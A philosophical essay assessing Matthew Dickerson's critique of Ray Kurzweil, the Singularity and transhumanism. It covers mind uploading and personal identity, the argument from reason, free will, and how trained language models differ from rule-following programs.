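# Matthew Dickerson's critique of Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity and transhumanism

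## The book and the view of the person it opposes

Matthew Dickerson's *The Mind and the Machine* (2011) is a popular philosophy book about whether a human being is a complex biochemical computer. Dickerson, who teaches computer science at Middlebury College in Vermont, argues that people are more than that. One of his main opponents is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts that people will merge with their machines around the middle of this century. Kurzweil calls this turning point the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. His forecasts are central to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, including death. Many transhumanists hope for uploading (Dickerson usually says "downloading"), which means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer.

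Dickerson received his doctorate from Cornell in 1989 and has worked mainly in computational geometry, the study of algorithms for problems about points and shapes. He also writes about fantasy literature, especially the work of J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis. His *Following Gandalf* (2003) is about moral choice in *The Lord of the Rings*, and he has co-written books on the environmental thought of both authors. These interests shape *The Mind and the Machine* at least as much as his technical work does. Its introduction has a passage on Gandalf's joy but no technical argument about what computers can or cannot do.

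Brazos Press published the first edition. Wipf and Stock followed with a revised edition, *The Mind and the Machine* (2016), which Lutterworth Press (2017) then issued in Britain. Dickerson, in *The Mind and the Machine*, works through the same subjects twice, first on the assumption that people are machines and then from a Christian standpoint:

| Subject | First half: "Implications of a Human Machine" | Second half: "The Spiritual Human" |
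|---|---|---|
| Creativity and heroism | 2. Physicalism, Creativity, and Heroism | 5. Affirming the Creative and the Heroic |
| The natural world | 3. Naturalism and Nature: The Ecology of Physicalism | 6. Body, Spirit, and the Value of Creation |
| Reason and science | 4. Reason, Science, and the Mind as a Physical Brain | 7. A Biblical Defense of Reason and Science |

An opening chapter, "Ghosts, Machines, and the Nature of Light", comes before these pairs, and a closing one, "The Integrated Person", comes after them.

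### What Kurzweil forecasts

Kurzweil bases his dates on a trend in the price of computing, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology gets exponentially cheaper. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had estimated that matching a human being would take about a trillion calculations per second, then used the trend to find the year when that much computing would become affordable, which was 2029. In 1999, the year of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human one) and be able to do anything a human can do. He recalls that experts at a Stanford conference agreed this would happen but on average expected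 it to take a hundred years.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the forecast to about 2045. Dickerson quotes its definition of the Singularity as a "period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that human life will never be the same. He also reports the claim that biological and computer intelligence will eventually merge until nobody can tell them apart.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the 2045 date and wrote that progress was on schedule. A dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the 2005 book came out. His definition of the Singularity now emphasizes an event, the point at which nanotechnology extends human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power millions of times. Kurzweil stresses that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect the rate of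 change to become infinite.

His statements have changed little since then. He told Science Friday that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2029, but he saw no reason to revise the date. In an October 2025 lecture, covered by MIT News in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he predicted that brains would connect directly to the cloud in the 2030s, with molecule-sized robots entering through the capillaries. In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still held to both 2029 and 2045.

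Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress gives back a year of life expectancy for every year a person lives. In 2024 he predicted this would happen between 2029 and 2035, and he now says about 2032. Gefen (2026) notes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil accepts people would still die from accidents, violence and infections.

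The science writer Sam Kean doubts the timetable. In *We Are the Borg*, his review of the 2024 book for The American Scholar, he objects that laboratories must still test drugs on living bodies and that crops take time to grow, however fast computers become. He also points out that Kurzweil admits no one knows much about how human cognition works, which makes it hard to see how engineers could join a brain to a very different kind of machine by the late 2030s.

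Others now think Kurzweil was too cautious. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, lists technology leaders who have declared this year that the Singularity is already under way, among them Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Clark, however, was using the word as the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did when he popularised it in 1993, to mean that AI speeds up progress until humans struggle to keep pace. There is good evidence for something like that. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated papers addressing more than 370 outstanding problems in mathematics. Kurzweil's Singularity also requires people to merge with the machines, and Dickerson objects to the idea of a person that makes such a merger look like a continuation of human life. He could accept every date on Kurzweil's chart and still make this objection.

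In the Lutterworth Press introduction, Dickerson writes that if a person is a kind of computer, it might be possible to "get rid of our current biological minds" and replace them with silicon ones, or at least to use silicon to enhance the minds people have. This much-repeated line is his own inference from the computer view, and it comes just before he introduces Kurzweil as one of that view's chief proponents. In *The Mind and the Machine*, a review of the first edition in DTS Voice, the theologian Glenn Kreider attributes a version of the sentence to Kurzweil and omits the words about enhancement, which are the closest to how Kurzweil himself talks. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which discusses merging with AI, Kurzweil described putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". Dickerson's inference has some basis, since Kurzweil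 does expect thinking to become largely nonbiological. But Kurzweil presents the change as growth, and a critic who has him proposing to discard the mind makes his view easier to attack.

### Five doctrines and how they connect

Dickerson sees a philosophy behind the forecasts, and he thinks it has spread far beyond Kurzweil's readers. He mentions films such as *Tron* and *Transcendence*, and an organisation that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt had founded in Dickerson's own small town of Bristol, Vermont, to work towards immortality through uploading. In the introduction he breaks this philosophy into five doctrines.

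Dickerson discusses a strict form of naturalism, the view that the physical, natural world is all there is. Materialism is the belief that matter is enough to explain everything. He treats it as a consequence of naturalism, because if only matter exists, then every effect has a material cause, and natural science can in principle study all of reality. Physicalism, in a definition he borrows from the philosopher David O'Hara, is materialism applied to the mind. It holds that the brain and the laws of physics and chemistry fully explain the mind. Dickerson regards these three terms as almost interchangeable.

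Causal closure is the assumption that every physical event has only physical causes. A person could accept it and still believe in spirits, as long as the spirits never affected the physical world. Dickerson gives this doctrine the most weight. He argues that it is a philosophical belief, which may be true or false, and that people often mistake it for a scientific finding. He compares it to a regional accent, which people notice in others but not in themselves.

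Determinism is the view that everything that will happen is already fixed. Some religious believers hold it because they think God settles every event, but Dickerson sets that version aside. He uses "strict determinism" to mean the claim that the state of the universe and the laws of physics together settle the whole future.

If only physical things exist, then everything that happens in the physical world has physical causes, which is the doctrine of causal closure. If the mind is also nothing more than the working brain, then a thought is a physical event, and both the thought and the bodily movement that follows it have only physical causes. If the laws of physics also allow just one outcome from any given state of the universe, then the thought and the movement were determined long before the person was born. Dickerson compares such a person to a biochemical computer that already contains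 its complete program. AI and Faith's *The Mind and the Machine*, a sympathetic review from an organisation that Dickerson advises, reports that he finds this view in Kurzweil: programs determine what a computer does, and the "programs" in our brains determine what we do.

A person can accept the first steps of this chain and reject the later ones. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, denied that spirit exists but also denied that the mind reduces to the brain. Dickerson says in a footnote that he finds it hard to hold this position consistently, and that his reasons fall outside the scope of the book. The omission matters because he presents the debate as one between two mutually exclusive views, and Searle's position fits neither neatly.

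### Why chance does not help

Quantum physics raises an obvious objection to the supposition that the laws of physics allow only one outcome. According to the standard theory, some subatomic events are random, and nobody could predict them even with perfect knowledge. Some physicists suspect that undiscovered deterministic laws explain these events, while others think the randomness is real. If the randomness is real, the future is not fixed, and a physicalist can reject strict determinism without giving up causal closure.

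Dickerson accepts all of this but denies that it makes room for free will. If a random event in someone's brain gave them a seventy per cent chance of telling the truth and a thirty per cent chance of lying, a repeat of the same moment might turn out differently. But the person would have no more control over the result, since the only causes would still be physical laws and physical chance. Adding a random number generator to a computer does not make it choose freely either. Dickerson concludes that physicalism with randomness is in practice the same as physicalism without it, and for the first four chapters he uses "determinism" broadly, as a synonym for physicalism. Readers who assume the narrower meaning will think that quantum mechanics refutes him.

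Dickerson is slightly wrong about the physics when he writes that quantum particles follow no currently known laws. Quantum theory gives exact laws for the probabilities and leaves only the individual outcomes open. The error does not undermine his point that randomness does not provide free will, which many philosophers who disagree with him about free will would accept. Compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if physical causes determine their actions, do not usually base freedom on randomness. They would object to his next claim, that under physicalism the laws and chance determine what a person does and the person's will does not. For a compatibilist, the will is itself a process in the brain, so an action can come from both physical causes and the will. Much of what Dickerson later concludes from physicalism depends on ruling out this possibility.

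### Thesis and method

Dickerson argues that anyone who takes physicalism seriously must deny the importance of creativity, heroism and healthy ecology, and also of reason and science, which he says surprised him. His alternative, integrative dualism, holds that body and spirit are distinct but closely united, and that both are good. He argues that under this view all of these things keep their importance. Besides Kurzweil, he responds to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the mathematician and philosopher Bertrand Russell.

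Dickerson argues for his thesis indirectly. He asks what would follow for human life if naturalism were true, and then asks the same about theism. He says he will not offer evidence for or against naturalism or the existence of God, partly because he thinks no experiment could settle the matter. He grants that neuroscience may well show whether the brain works as a computer, but he argues that research on the physical brain cannot show whether a person is anything more than a physical brain and body. By the same reasoning, a machine that passed every test Kurzweil has set for 2029 would not answer that question either.

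In the Lutterworth Press introduction, Dickerson distinguishes pleasure, which belongs to the body, from happiness, which belongs to the mind, and joy, which belongs to the spirit. He has been happy while shivering in an icy river with numb feet, because he was holding a fish he had just caught. Joy can be present even without happiness, as in Tolkien's Gandalf, whose careworn face hides a great joy in one of the story's darkest hours. If only the body exists, Dickerson reasons, joy must be a chemical state of the brain, and people who understood this would pursue pleasure rather than endure bodily pain for the sake of joy. He thinks modern Western culture largely does pursue pleasure in this way, and he connects its reliance on pharmaceuticals with the belief that only the body exists.

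The first part of this inference is sound, since a physicalist does have to say that joy is a state of the brain. The second part is much weaker. Joy and the pleasure of eating chocolate can both be brain states and still be very different, and a person can have good reason to prefer one to the other. Dickerson concedes that people would still experience what we call joy. They would have to give up a belief about where it comes from, but he needs a further argument to show that its value depends on that belief. His evidence about the pleasure-seeking culture is a correlation, and a consumer economy might produce the same habits among people who firmly believe in the soul.

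## Uploading and the promise of machine immortality

Of all Kurzweil's forecasts, uploading depends most directly on what a person is. On the pattern view, a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as that pattern continues, which could in principle happen in a computer as well as in a brain. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical 2025 book chapter about Kurzweil, quotes him as saying in a 2009 interview that "a person is a mind file." He added that people have no backup, so their software dies with their hardware.

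Kurzweil starts his argument for this view from the way the body replaces its own matter. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) writes that a neuron's structural filaments have a half-life of about ten minutes, that the proteins powering its synapses last about an hour, and that within a month the neuron has replaced all its molecules. He concludes that he is made of completely different stuff from a month ago and that only the organisation of that stuff has persisted, like the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

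The figures overstate the turnover, since a neuron keeps most of its DNA for life, but hardly anyone would identify a person with those molecules. The last step is weaker, because a living brain or body also persists while its matter changes. The turnover therefore does not show that a person is the pattern rather than the organism that has it.

### From copying to gradual replacement

In *The Story of the 21st Century*, a Technology Review interview (Zacks, 2000), Kurzweil explained how he came to imagine scanning a brain and recreating the person in a computer. People doubted that scanners could record enough detail, so he thought of robots the size of blood cells that would carry tiny scanners through every capillary and communicate over a wireless network. A computer could then run the recorded mind. He expected this to be feasible within about thirty years and said that nanotechnology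 and AI would give people "a real shot at immortality". United Church of God's *There Were Cyborgs on the Earth in Those Days*, a religious response to his 1999 book, sums up the promise as immortality through frequent backups.

Zacks also asked Kurzweil whether he would be among the first to leave his body. Kurzweil imagined waking up to hear that someone had copied him in the night and that nobody needed the old Ray any more. He would wish the new Ray well and probably envy him, but he would still be in his old body. He said of how a person would get from the old body into the copy, "I haven't quite figured that out yet".

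Two years later, in *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) turned this story into an argument that the copy cannot be him, because he could be alive and unaware that it exists. Destroying the original would then be the end of him, even if nobody else noticed. Replacing him gradually would also leave a new Ray and no old Ray, so that seems to be the end of him too. But the body already replaces its own matter all the time, so he asked, but did not settle, whether he was constantly being replaced by someone else who merely seemed like him.

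The 2005 book repeats it, and Kurzweil says only that he still regards himself as a pattern that persists in time. He also accepts that if cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, led future engineers to rebuild him from new materials, the result would be "Ray 2", someone else. Yet according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his fallback plan is for future machines to scan his frozen corpse.

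By 2012 Kurzweil had chosen gradual replacement. *This is your brain on neural implants* (Kurzweil, 2012) describes a patient who has a small part of the brain replaced, much as people with Parkinson's disease already receive implants. The patient is plainly the same person afterwards. More operations follow until the whole brain is nonbiological, and there is never a second person who could claim to be the patient. A copy made overnight, by contrast, is a different person. Kurzweil's 2024 forecast that people will add virtual neurons to their living brains fits the gradual route.

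Kurzweil admits that the two procedures have entirely equivalent results. If only one result is you, the pattern alone doesn't determine whether something is you, and an unbroken history must count as well. This is a big change from the "mind file", because a file is the same file however it got onto the disk. It also undermines his cherished plan to recreate his father, who died in 1970. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how he wants an AI to do this from fifty boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father. No continuous process would connect the resulting program to his father. Kurzweil concedes that one could argue it would not be his father, though he thinks it might be more like his father than his father himself would be, had he lived.

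### Dickerson's objection

Dickerson objects to the premise of uploading but does not dispute the engineering. *Why Any of This Matters* (2017), the introduction to his revised edition, finds the premise in the film *Tron* (1982), where a computer scans the hero's entire body into its memory, which assumes that a person is "reducible to a pattern of data". The idea of downloading a mind in *Transcendence* (2014) comes directly from the Singularity. He is more careful about *The Matrix*. Its characters live in a virtual world but still seem to depend on their biological brains, so the film leaves open whether consciousness reduces to code. The films are weak evidence that the computer view of people has spread, since audiences also enjoy ghost stories without believing in ghosts.

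Martine Rothblatt's work in Bristol is a better example. Rothblatt, who also founded Sirius Satellite Radio and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, had set up a nonprofit, the Terasem Movement Foundation, and a related religious organisation, Terasem Movement Transreligion. The foundation's robot BINA48, a talking head modelled on Rothblatt's wife, Bina, appeared on *The Colbert Report* in 2014. Kurzweil thanks Martine Rothblatt in his 2024 book for their long collaboration. BINA48 also shows the copying problem in a crude form, because Bina Rothblatt was alive when engineers built the robot and it was obvious which of the two was Bina.

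Dickerson then asks what would happen if people irreversibly remade themselves based on an assumption that turned out to be false: "What will we be transformed into?" He doesn't answer this in his introduction, but Kurzweil's thought experiment suggests that people might die and leave convincing replicas behind. The mistake would be very hard to detect, because every replica would sincerely report that it had survived. Dickerson's question is therefore a good reason for caution, even for someone who thinks he is probably wrong about the spirit.

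Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's latest book. He argues that Kurzweil slides from "brain" to "mind" and treats both as information, even though the mind is immaterial and grasps meaning. He is right that a stored file does not think, but people who hope to upload their minds are thinking of a running process, and a simulation sometimes has the property it simulates and sometimes lacks it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, while a simulated computer is a computer. Critics and defenders of uploading disagree about which of these a simulated mind would resemble, and Morgan's claim that the mind is immaterial does not settle the question.

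Dickerson describes physicalism as leaving "the person as just body", and he treats Kurzweil as a leading example. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, sees a split between mind and body in the same ideas. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a movement that Geraci calls "Apocalyptic AI", shaped mainly by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Its believers separate mind from body, software from hardware, and machine from biology. They feel trapped by slow biological learning and mortal bodies, and expect to escape by uploading themselves into a new world of computation. Geraci traces this structure to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, including the Book of Revelation.

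Kurzweil rejects the idea of a spiritual level outside this world and calls himself a "patternist". In his view, the pattern always needs something physical to carry it, so he is not a dualist in Dickerson's sense. But as Geraci noticed, uploading makes sense only if a person can leave one body for another. A physicalist who thinks that a person simply is a living body has to deny this, a difference that Dickerson's classification hides.

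### When the original is still alive

Suppose a clinic scans Dave's brain on Monday without harming him, and on Tuesday a computer starts running the resulting program. Chalmers calls the man BioDave and the program DigiDave. Both remember Monday's breakfast and believe they are Dave, but Dave has only one house and one set of friends.

Anyone who holds the pattern view without qualification should say that both are Dave, since both carry on his pattern. But then they are the same person, even though by Tuesday evening they have different experiences and may want different things. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that when one person divides into two, the original can survive as both without being identical to either, and that this kind of survival is what matters. His answer doesn't settle which of them owns Dave's house. Another answer is that Dave is whichever of the two continues him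 most closely, which is BioDave as long as he lives. DigiDave could then become Dave merely because BioDave died, although nothing about DigiDave had changed. Kurzweil avoids both answers by treating the copy as somebody else.

A biological physicalist thinks a person is a living organism, or its brain, and nothing more. On this view, BioDave is Dave because he has Dave's brain, and DigiDave is a replica. If consciousness also requires biology, DigiDave has no experiences, however well he talks.

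Dickerson's introduction does not discuss such a case, but his general view suggests how a dualist would judge it. A scanner records only physical facts, so it would miss a nonphysical spirit. BioDave would therefore be Dave, and DigiDave would be at most a machine with Dave's memories. But Dickerson cannot object to a change of body in itself, because he mentions that a spirit that outlives its body might later have a new and different one. He has to deny that engineers could give a spirit a new body by copying data.

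The dualist and the biological physicalist reach the same conclusion, though only the dualist appeals to a soul. Killing BioDave does not solve the problem. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. By the same reasoning, if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

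In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 931 professional philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies. Among philosophers with a biological view of identity, 70% chose death, compared with 47% of those who think identity is a further fact beyond biology and psychology, the group closest to believers in a soul. Philosophers might have answered differently about uploading, but these figures do not suggest that fear of replacement comes mainly from religion.

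Gradual replacement is harder for a critic to reject. Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills him, and if none does, he is still Dave after a hundred months. A critic could say that he survives to a smaller and smaller degree, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone. Dickerson is in no better position than the biological physicalist. He says that a person's mind might remain largely unchanged as the body's cells are replaced, and he would need to explain when the spirit leaves during the hundred months.

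The same reasoning extends to faster surgery. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he presumably survives one that takes hours, and perhaps one that takes seconds. It is then unclear why replacing everything at once should kill him. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve Dave's identity, as they may preserve a ship's when sailors replace it plank by plank. Chalmers himself leans towards optimism. He is reasonably confident that he would survive a gradual upload, but would hesitate before one that destroyed his brain at once.

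### What a working upload would show

Dickerson claims that neuroscience is "irrelevant" to whether humans are computers. This is true if humans have a spirit that never affects the brain, because neuroscientists would find no trace of it. He would also be right to say that physical knowledge leaves a question about consciousness open. Chalmers notes that there is no "consciousness meter", and that a complete physical description of a mouse would not seem to tell us what it is like to be one.

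But Dickerson gives the spirit a causal role. He rejects causal closure and wants the human will to affect what people do. If it does so from outside physics, some neuron in the brain must fire, or fail to fire, when physical causes alone would have led to something else. Neuroscientists could look for such events. These events would be hard to spot if the spirit worked through processes that physics treats as random, but a steady influence would change the odds and show up in enough data.

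In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) considers this kind of dualism as an objection to brain emulation, the simulation of a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that every organ of the body appears to be a system of parts that follow physical laws, and that the brain seems to be no exception. He finds little evidence that nonphysical processes interfere with it, but does not consider the matter entirely settled. Neuroscience is therefore relevant to Dickerson's question but has not answered it.

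A faithful upload would be a sharper test. Engineers would build DigiDave from physical information alone, so if a spirit had contributed to Dave's choices, that contribution should be missing. Suppose DigiDave spends years writing songs, keeping promises and taking risks for his friends, just as Dave would have. Dickerson could say that the machine has acquired a spirit, but then he would have to accept that a machine can be a spiritual being. He could say that the spirit never affected Dave's behaviour, but then he would have given up his case against causal closure. He might also argue that a lifetime of spiritual influence had shaped the brain that the clinic scanned, and that DigiDave was still acting on the habits it had formed. This would become less believable with every new situation that DigiDave handled as Dave would have. A working upload would therefore be strong evidence against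 Dickerson, though not proof. A failed one would show much less, because the scan might have been too coarse.

Nobody can run this test yet. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a consortium of American researchers, published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. The researchers had to cut the tissue into thousands of slices to map it. A wiring map is also some way from a working simulation. *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living human brain, which Kurzweil's capillary robots would have to do.

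Chalmers also has a reply that does not depend on physicalism. He is a kind of dualist who thinks consciousness involves fundamental properties beyond those of physics, yet he argues that a good enough upload would probably be conscious. He returns to gradual replacement. If Dave's consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, would have switched off a full inner life. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while insisting, and apparently believing, that his colour vision was perfect. Chalmers finds both possibilities much harder to accept than the third, that consciousness stays.

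The argument assumes that circuits can copy everything relevant that a neuron does, which Dickerson would dispute if a spirit acts on neurons. But a working upload would support that assumption, and a person could then reject physicalism and still expect an upload to have experiences. Dickerson excludes this position by offering only two options, that a person is a biochemical computer or a spiritual being. Even if DigiDave were conscious and like Dave in every respect, he could be someone else, so Kurzweil would need a further argument before he could promise anyone immortality.

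## Whether a machine can reason, choose and create

Uploading would fail for a simpler reason if computers could not reason at all, because no program could then carry on a human mind. Dickerson argued that they cannot in a lecture at Corban University, a Christian college in Oregon, called "Can Computers Reason (and Enjoy Sex)?" Kurzweil was his target. According to a short report in the campus newspaper, The Hilltop, the argument ran roughly like this:

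1. Computers simply follow preprogrammed instructions and cannot tell whether a command is good or bad.
2. So computers cannot reason.
3. If humans are computers, then humans cannot reason either, and social and doctrinal programming defines them.
4. But humans do reason.
5. So humans are not computers. Reason takes freedom and spirit, which means that humans are more than machines.

The newspaper leaves the fourth step implicit, but the argument needs it. Dickerson gave a talk with nearly the same title at Taylor University in 2016 and, according to Fellowship & Fairydust, answered no to both questions. On 28 September 2017 he debated "Is the Mind a Machine?" at the University of Waterloo with Jeff Orchard, a computer scientist who studies how neurons compute. In *Is the Mind a Machine?*, McEwan announced the Veritas Forum event as a dialogue between a Christian and a naturalistic perspective.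 Orchard's note, the University of Waterloo's *Debate* (2017), records the date and topic but none of the arguments.

The lecture's argument is valid up to the conclusion that humans are not computers, but a physicalist can start from the opposite claim. If humans are computers and humans reason, then some computers reason, and the argument's second step, which denies this, is false. To answer the physicalist, Dickerson needs grounds for denying that computers reason that don't already assume humans are not computers. He argues that computers follow instructions. That describes a payroll program well, but people who call the brain a computer do not mean that somebody wrote instructions for it. In a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil described human thinking as the unpredictable interaction of millions of "self-organizing chaotic processes", and added that engineers could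 build machines the same way.

### Reasons and causes

The book has a better argument, which does not depend on how programmers work. According to AI and Faith's reviewer, Dickerson argues that if our thoughts are fixed in advance, what we call reason is only a psychological predisposition to believe a particular thing. Science would then be suspect too, because it depends on reasoning.

Suppose a juror studies some bank records and concludes that the accountant stole the money. If physicalism is true, a chain of physical events in her brain led to that conclusion. Dickerson worries that the juror would then believe in the theft only because her neurons fired, whether or not the records proved it.

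Physicalists reply that a belief is itself a state of the brain, so it can be a cause like any other. Dickerson, in a passage of the book that Kreider quotes, observes that people act as though their beliefs could "be causes of effects in the physical realm", and concludes that something more than physical nature must exist. The conclusion does not follow, because a physicalist can agree that the juror's belief makes her raise her hand to vote guilty, since brain states cause bodily movements.

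Dickerson's best answer would be that this makes the belief a cause but gives its meaning no role. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difference with a soprano whose high note may shatter a glass, though the meaning of the words she is singing has nothing to do with it. Perhaps a belief likewise moves the juror's hand only through its physical properties. The physicalist can reply that a physically determined process can still follow the evidence. The juror's brain is sensitive to evidence in a way that the glass is not sensitive to words, because years of schooling and correction have shaped it to respond differently to records that show a theft and records that don't. If the accountant had been honest, the figures would have been different and the juror would probably have voted the other way.

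C. S. Lewis had made a similar argument in *Miracles* (1947). He wrote that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. Naturalism, he argued, traces every thought to such causes and so discredits the reasoning that leads people to accept it. In February 1948 the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised the argument at Oxford's Socratic Club. She objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes, such as wishful thinking, with merely non-rational ones, such as events in the brain. If a man believes he is talented because he badly wants to be, that is a reason to distrust him, but the involvement of neurons is not, because neurons are also involved when people reason well. She also argued that fully explaining what caused someone to accept an argument does not settle whether the argument is valid.

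Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, asking how seeing that one thing follows from another could produce a belief if physical causes were already enough to produce it. Anscombe thought this version much more serious, but it still did not persuade her. Her original criticism applies directly to the argument in AI and Faith's review, and the 1960 version is closer to what Dickerson needs. It is unclear whether Dickerson took anything from either version. Kreider mentions Lewis only in connection with the second half of the book, while the argument about reason is in the first. Middlebury College's *Humans, Computers, & Souls* (2012), the listing for a seminar Dickerson taught, puts Lewis on the reading list with Dennett and Kurzweil without naming a text.

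In AI and Faith's later *Featured Interview*, Dickerson puts the issue more sharply by asking whether humans can reason "with any normative value", that is, whether there is a right and a wrong way for them to think. A broken calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. It is wrong only by the standard of the people who made it and use it. If nobody made the brain, its standard must come from somewhere else. Physicalists have suggested natural selection, which tends to remove animals that are badly mistaken about predators, and the way people correct one another. Neither obviously explains why a proof about infinite sets is correct. This is a real difficulty for physicalism, but adding a spirit doesn't remove it, because a spirit could also cause false beliefs. Dickerson therefore also needs to claim that God made the spirit to find the truth.

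### Choice, heroism and creativity

AI and Faith's reviewer calls free will the physicalists' Achilles heel. Without it, the reviewer writes, Mother Teresa would deserve no praise and Hitler no condemnation. Creativity would be impossible, as would heroism in the sense of freely chosen self-sacrifice for others. The reviewer adds that the physicalists Dickerson quotes, including Dennett, all make clear that their view leaves no room for free will.

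Dennett defended compatibilism for decades, most fully in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003), so he does not belong on that list. He argued that the kind of freedom worth wanting is the ability to foresee an action's consequences, weigh reasons and change course. A brain made entirely of matter can have that ability, and some brains have more of it than others.

If one man runs into a burning house because he hears a child inside, and a panicking crowd pushes another man through the same door, physical causes explain both movements. But only the first man goes in out of concern for the child, and he would have stayed outside if he had known the house was empty. A compatibilist praises him for that concern and has no reason to praise the other man, and so can still distinguish a hero from a bystander.

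Dickerson could respond with an argument that Peter van Inwagen developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, the rescue follows from the laws of nature together with events from before the rescuer was born. Neither the laws nor those events are up to him, so the rescue is not up to him either. Compatibilists reject the last step, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

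Even if van Inwagen is right, Dickerson still has to explain how a spirit could choose more freely than a brain. If the rescuer went in because his spirit was brave, that bravery was no more up to him than the wiring of his brain, since he did not create his own spirit. If nothing about him settled the choice, it resembles the random event in the brain that Dickerson himself refuses to count as freedom. Some philosophers answer that a person can begin an action that is neither determined by anything nor a matter of chance. Dickerson has to rely on an answer of this kind, though it is hard to say what it means.

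The argument about creativity depends on the same premise, that nothing a person was determined to make can be truly creative. Dickerson's experience as a novelist fits this premise badly. He told Fellowship & Fairydust that he has to give "freedom to the story itself", that whole characters have appeared unplanned, and that some reacted in ways he did not expect. A physicalist would say that his brain did work he could not observe. He also described an analytical part of his mind that attends to the craft. He presumably decides which surprises to keep, and those decisions may be free in his sense, but the surprises themselves do not sound like choices.

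### Living as though physicalism were false

In the book, Dickerson also accuses physicalists of inconsistency. In a sentence that AI and Faith's reviewer quotes, he writes that even the fiercest opponents of belief in a spirit "cannot actually live, speak, and write consistently" with their own denial of free will, creativity and heroism. They praise brave people and urge readers to change their minds.

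This is a fair challenge to someone like B. F. Skinner, who thought that science should give up the idea of an autonomous person but wrote books recommending a better society. It doesn't apply to Dennett, who never claimed that choice and praise were illusions. Failing to live by a view also doesn't show that the view is false. Someone who knows that the two lines in an optical illusion are equal still sees one as longer.

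Dickerson could reply that free will is different because people cannot even argue without assuming it. Anyone who weighs the case for physicalism treats their conclusion as still open, and a belief this hard to give up might deserve more trust than the philosophical theory that conflicts with it. This reply is reasonable, but the belief people cannot give up is that their deliberation makes a difference to what they do. Compatibilists hold that belief too, so it does not support the view that a spirit makes our decisions over the view that a brain does.

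Dickerson's method of arguing from a view's consequences, which he announces in the Lutterworth Press introduction, has a wider problem. We can disprove a view by showing that it implies something we know to be false, but not by showing that it implies something we would hate to be true. Dickerson doesn't keep these arguments separate in the passages about heroism. Perhaps nobody deserves praise in the deep sense he has in mind, and the world is sadder than he believes.

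This criticism does not apply to his argument about reason, because its conclusion would make physicalism impossible to defend rationally, not just unwelcome. If physicalism implied that nobody has good grounds for believing anything, then nobody would have good grounds for believing physicalism, even if it were true. Reason is therefore the most important of Dickerson's examples, and his critique depends heavily on whether a purely physical thing can reason.

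### What trained machines can do

Dickerson's first premise, that computers simply follow preprogrammed instructions, fitted the famous machines of the 1990s quite well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second and rating them with a formula that programmers had designed. John Searle reported in The New York Review of Books that the formula used about 8,000 factors, and he said that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers.

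A modern language model, by contrast, contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and shifts each weight slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then give the model problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They write the training program but not the rules the finished model uses to tackle a problem, and they often cannot say what those rules are.

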